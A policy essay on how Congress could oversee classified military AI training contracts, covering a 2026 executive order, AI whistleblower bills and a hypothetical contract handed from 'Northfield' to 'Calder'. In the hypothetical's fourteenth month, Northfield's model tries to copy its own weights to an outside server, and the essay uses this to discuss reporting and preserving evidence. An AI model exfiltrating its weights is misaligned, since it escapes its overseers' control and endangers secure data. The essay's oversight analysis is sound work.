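On November 20, 2026, President Trump made it harder for Congress to get answers directly from contractors. Under his order, *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (White House, 2026), a company that receives a request from Congress about its work for the executive branch must immediately tell the White House and the agency that hired it. It must also withhold any communications that officials decide are covered by executive privilege, the president's power to keep some internal discussions confidential. The order applies to subcontractors too. A company that disobeys risks losing its contracts and the right to bid for new ones, according to *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (National Law Review, 2026).

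According to the order, officials will stop sharing sensitive information with contractors if it may not stay confidential. This concern is reasonable for an official's candid advice but weaker for the results of a company's own tests. The timing also matters because Democrats take control of both houses in January and plan to investigate government contracts, including some with companies linked to the president's family, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026).

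Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, called the order "clearly unconstitutional" in FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. Courts may have to decide, as they did when President Ford made a similar claim about AT&T in 1976. The new order does not change Congress's power to issue subpoenas and punish contempt, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026). A subpoenaed company could therefore be punished whether it answered or refused.

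An AI company that wanted to warn a committee about a secret use of its model would be especially vulnerable. Tillipman noted that whistleblower law does not protect a contractor from losing work for complying with a congressional request.

All this strengthens the case for reports that arrive on a schedule, before there is a dispute. A statute could require contractors to send certain notices directly to a committee, and a statute outranks an executive order. A president could still claim a constitutional right to withhold some of the contents. Under both of Gillibrand's bills, the company instead notifies the Pentagon, which then notifies the committees.

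Individual employees have more protection than companies, but existing law leaves gaps for people in intelligence work. The Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies who report security flaws, violations of law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in September 2026, which any one senator can block, and it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

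The bill would be useful because a model can be dangerous without violating any law. But a ban on retaliation would not give an engineer with secret evidence anyone authorized to receive it. Schiff's bill would add confidential and anonymous channels for people who report misuse of military AI. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests letting a surrogate argue the employee's case, through a process that must resolve the disagreement and not just record it. That would help an engineer on a small secret team, who may not stay anonymous for long if only three people could have known.

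### A contract that changes hands

In a hypothetical case with invented companies, a Pentagon office pays Northfield, an AI company, $120 million over two years to train its model on secret sonar recordings so that the model can pick out submarines. After that, the office gives the work to a rival, Calder, for $60 million.

When the Pentagon signs with Northfield, the Armed Services Committees would need about a page of facts, which they could understand without hearing any of the recordings. The page would list the office, the company, the version of the model that Northfield will start from, the price, the purpose and the type of secret data. It would also state who may keep the trained model afterwards, since its weights may hold traces of the recordings.

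The contract should settle several other points while Northfield still has competitors. It should list failed training runs and test results among the deliverables, since the company could otherwise withhold them. It should also let government testers try every new version before the Navy uses it, give GAO and the inspector general access to the logs, and require Northfield to help its successor.

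In the fourteenth month, Northfield's engineers discover that the model tried to copy its own weights to a server outside the test area. Gillibrand's June bill classes this with theft by a person, so the company would have 72 hours to report it and the Pentagon another seven days to tell the committees. The notice must identify the model and give a first assessment of the damage. The committee would also want to know whether the Navy was already using that version and who decided to continue or pause the work.

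The contract should make the engineers save a copy of the faulty model and its logs before they fix it, because they would naturally want to fix it at once and might overwrite the faulty version. Without the copy, an investigator would have to rely on Northfield's description of its own failure. The engineers could save both in an afternoon.

After two years, Calder takes over with its own model. The Pentagon can give Calder the recordings, the labels Northfield's staff added, the tests, and the record of what went wrong. It cannot simply hand over Northfield's weights, because they contain a commercial product worth far more than the contract. One solution is for Northfield to keep a single sealed copy in storage approved for secrets, delete the others, and let government investigators run the sealed copy for five years. Calder's model would then take the same tests. If Northfield's model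 had found 90 of 100 submarines and Calder's found 70, the committee would know that the new model had found 20 fewer.

If Northfield spent enough on research, the Banks-Gillibrand bill would cover it throughout, and it would certify its security about eight times. But Calder's $60 million contract is below the $100 million threshold. Unless Calder had other Pentagon AI work, the reports would stop when the secret data reached Calder.

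| Moment | Minimum the committee needs | What the two Gillibrand bills would provide |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | The company, office, price and purpose; the starting model; the type of secret data; who keeps the result | No notice that the research has begun |
| Incident | The version affected, the damage, whether the military is using it, who decided to go on, and proof that a copy exists | Much of this, within about ten days for a theft of weights |
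| Handover | The new company, total spending so far, what it received, and where the old model and logs are | No notice of the change |

The committee would need a way to enforce this, and the simplest is to withhold money. Congress could forbid the Pentagon to make its first payment to Calder until the handover notice arrives. Congress already sets similar conditions on new controlled access programs and on secret research into unidentified craft. Such a condition would have worked better on Total Information Awareness than a ban on "any successor program", because the new sponsor would have had to tell Congress what it was taking over before it could start paying.

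### Leaks, delay, cost and refusal

Sharing the notices with more people increases the risk that secrets will be lost or stolen. In January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost a secret paper about the hydrogen bomb on an overnight train to Washington. The Joint Committee's staff had written it and sent it to him for comment, and it was never found. A list of weaknesses in military AI could be just as valuable to a foreign government. The notices should therefore state that a flaw exists and how serious it is, but leave out the method. That should stay in the agency's or company's safe, where cleared staff can read it if they need to. The committees could also limit the most sensitive notices to a few members and technical aides, provided they review the limit every six months.

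Delay is less of a problem for research than for operations. The Pentagon already waits 30 days before starting a special access program, and a training contract takes far longer than that to negotiate. Urgent military uses may not allow time for advance notice, so Gillibrand's bill allows notice after the fact. Urgent warnings can also travel quickly if a channel is set up in advance. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a government system for critical intelligence, set up in 1959, that in its first year cut the time for a message to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

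The paperwork would be a small expense for companies that spend billions on research, but it could keep smaller ones out of defense work. The $100 million threshold protects them but misses contracts like Calder's. A better rule might require the one-page notices for every classified training contract and the 90-day certifications only from the largest suppliers. Northfield's contract runs at $5 million a month, so a handover with three months of overlap at a fifth of that rate would cost $3 million, a small fraction of what the government spent relearning how to make Fogbank.

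Capture is harder to prevent, because the experience that makes overseers competent also brings them closer to the industry. Evaluators who work in a company's offices may start to think like its staff or hope to join them. Committee members who serve for decades, as Holifield did, learn a great deal but may grow too fond of the subject. Short terms guard against this but leave committees with little experience. It would probably be better to let members stay, and to pay evaluators from public funds and move those evaluators between companies every couple of years. At least two committees should receive every notice, so that one enthusiastic chair cannot decide alone what deserves attention.

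Some companies may refuse secret work on these terms. An AI company that earns most of its money from the public can turn the work down more easily than a traditional contractor with one main customer. But the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was about how the military may use a model, while most of the terms here concern records and tests, which give a company less reason to object. The sealed copy of the weights would be the hardest term to agree on, and Northfield might accept it only if the copy stayed on its own premises. If the best supplier still refused, the Pentagon might reasonably decide that it needed the model anyway. Before signing, it should then have to tell the committees which term it had given up.
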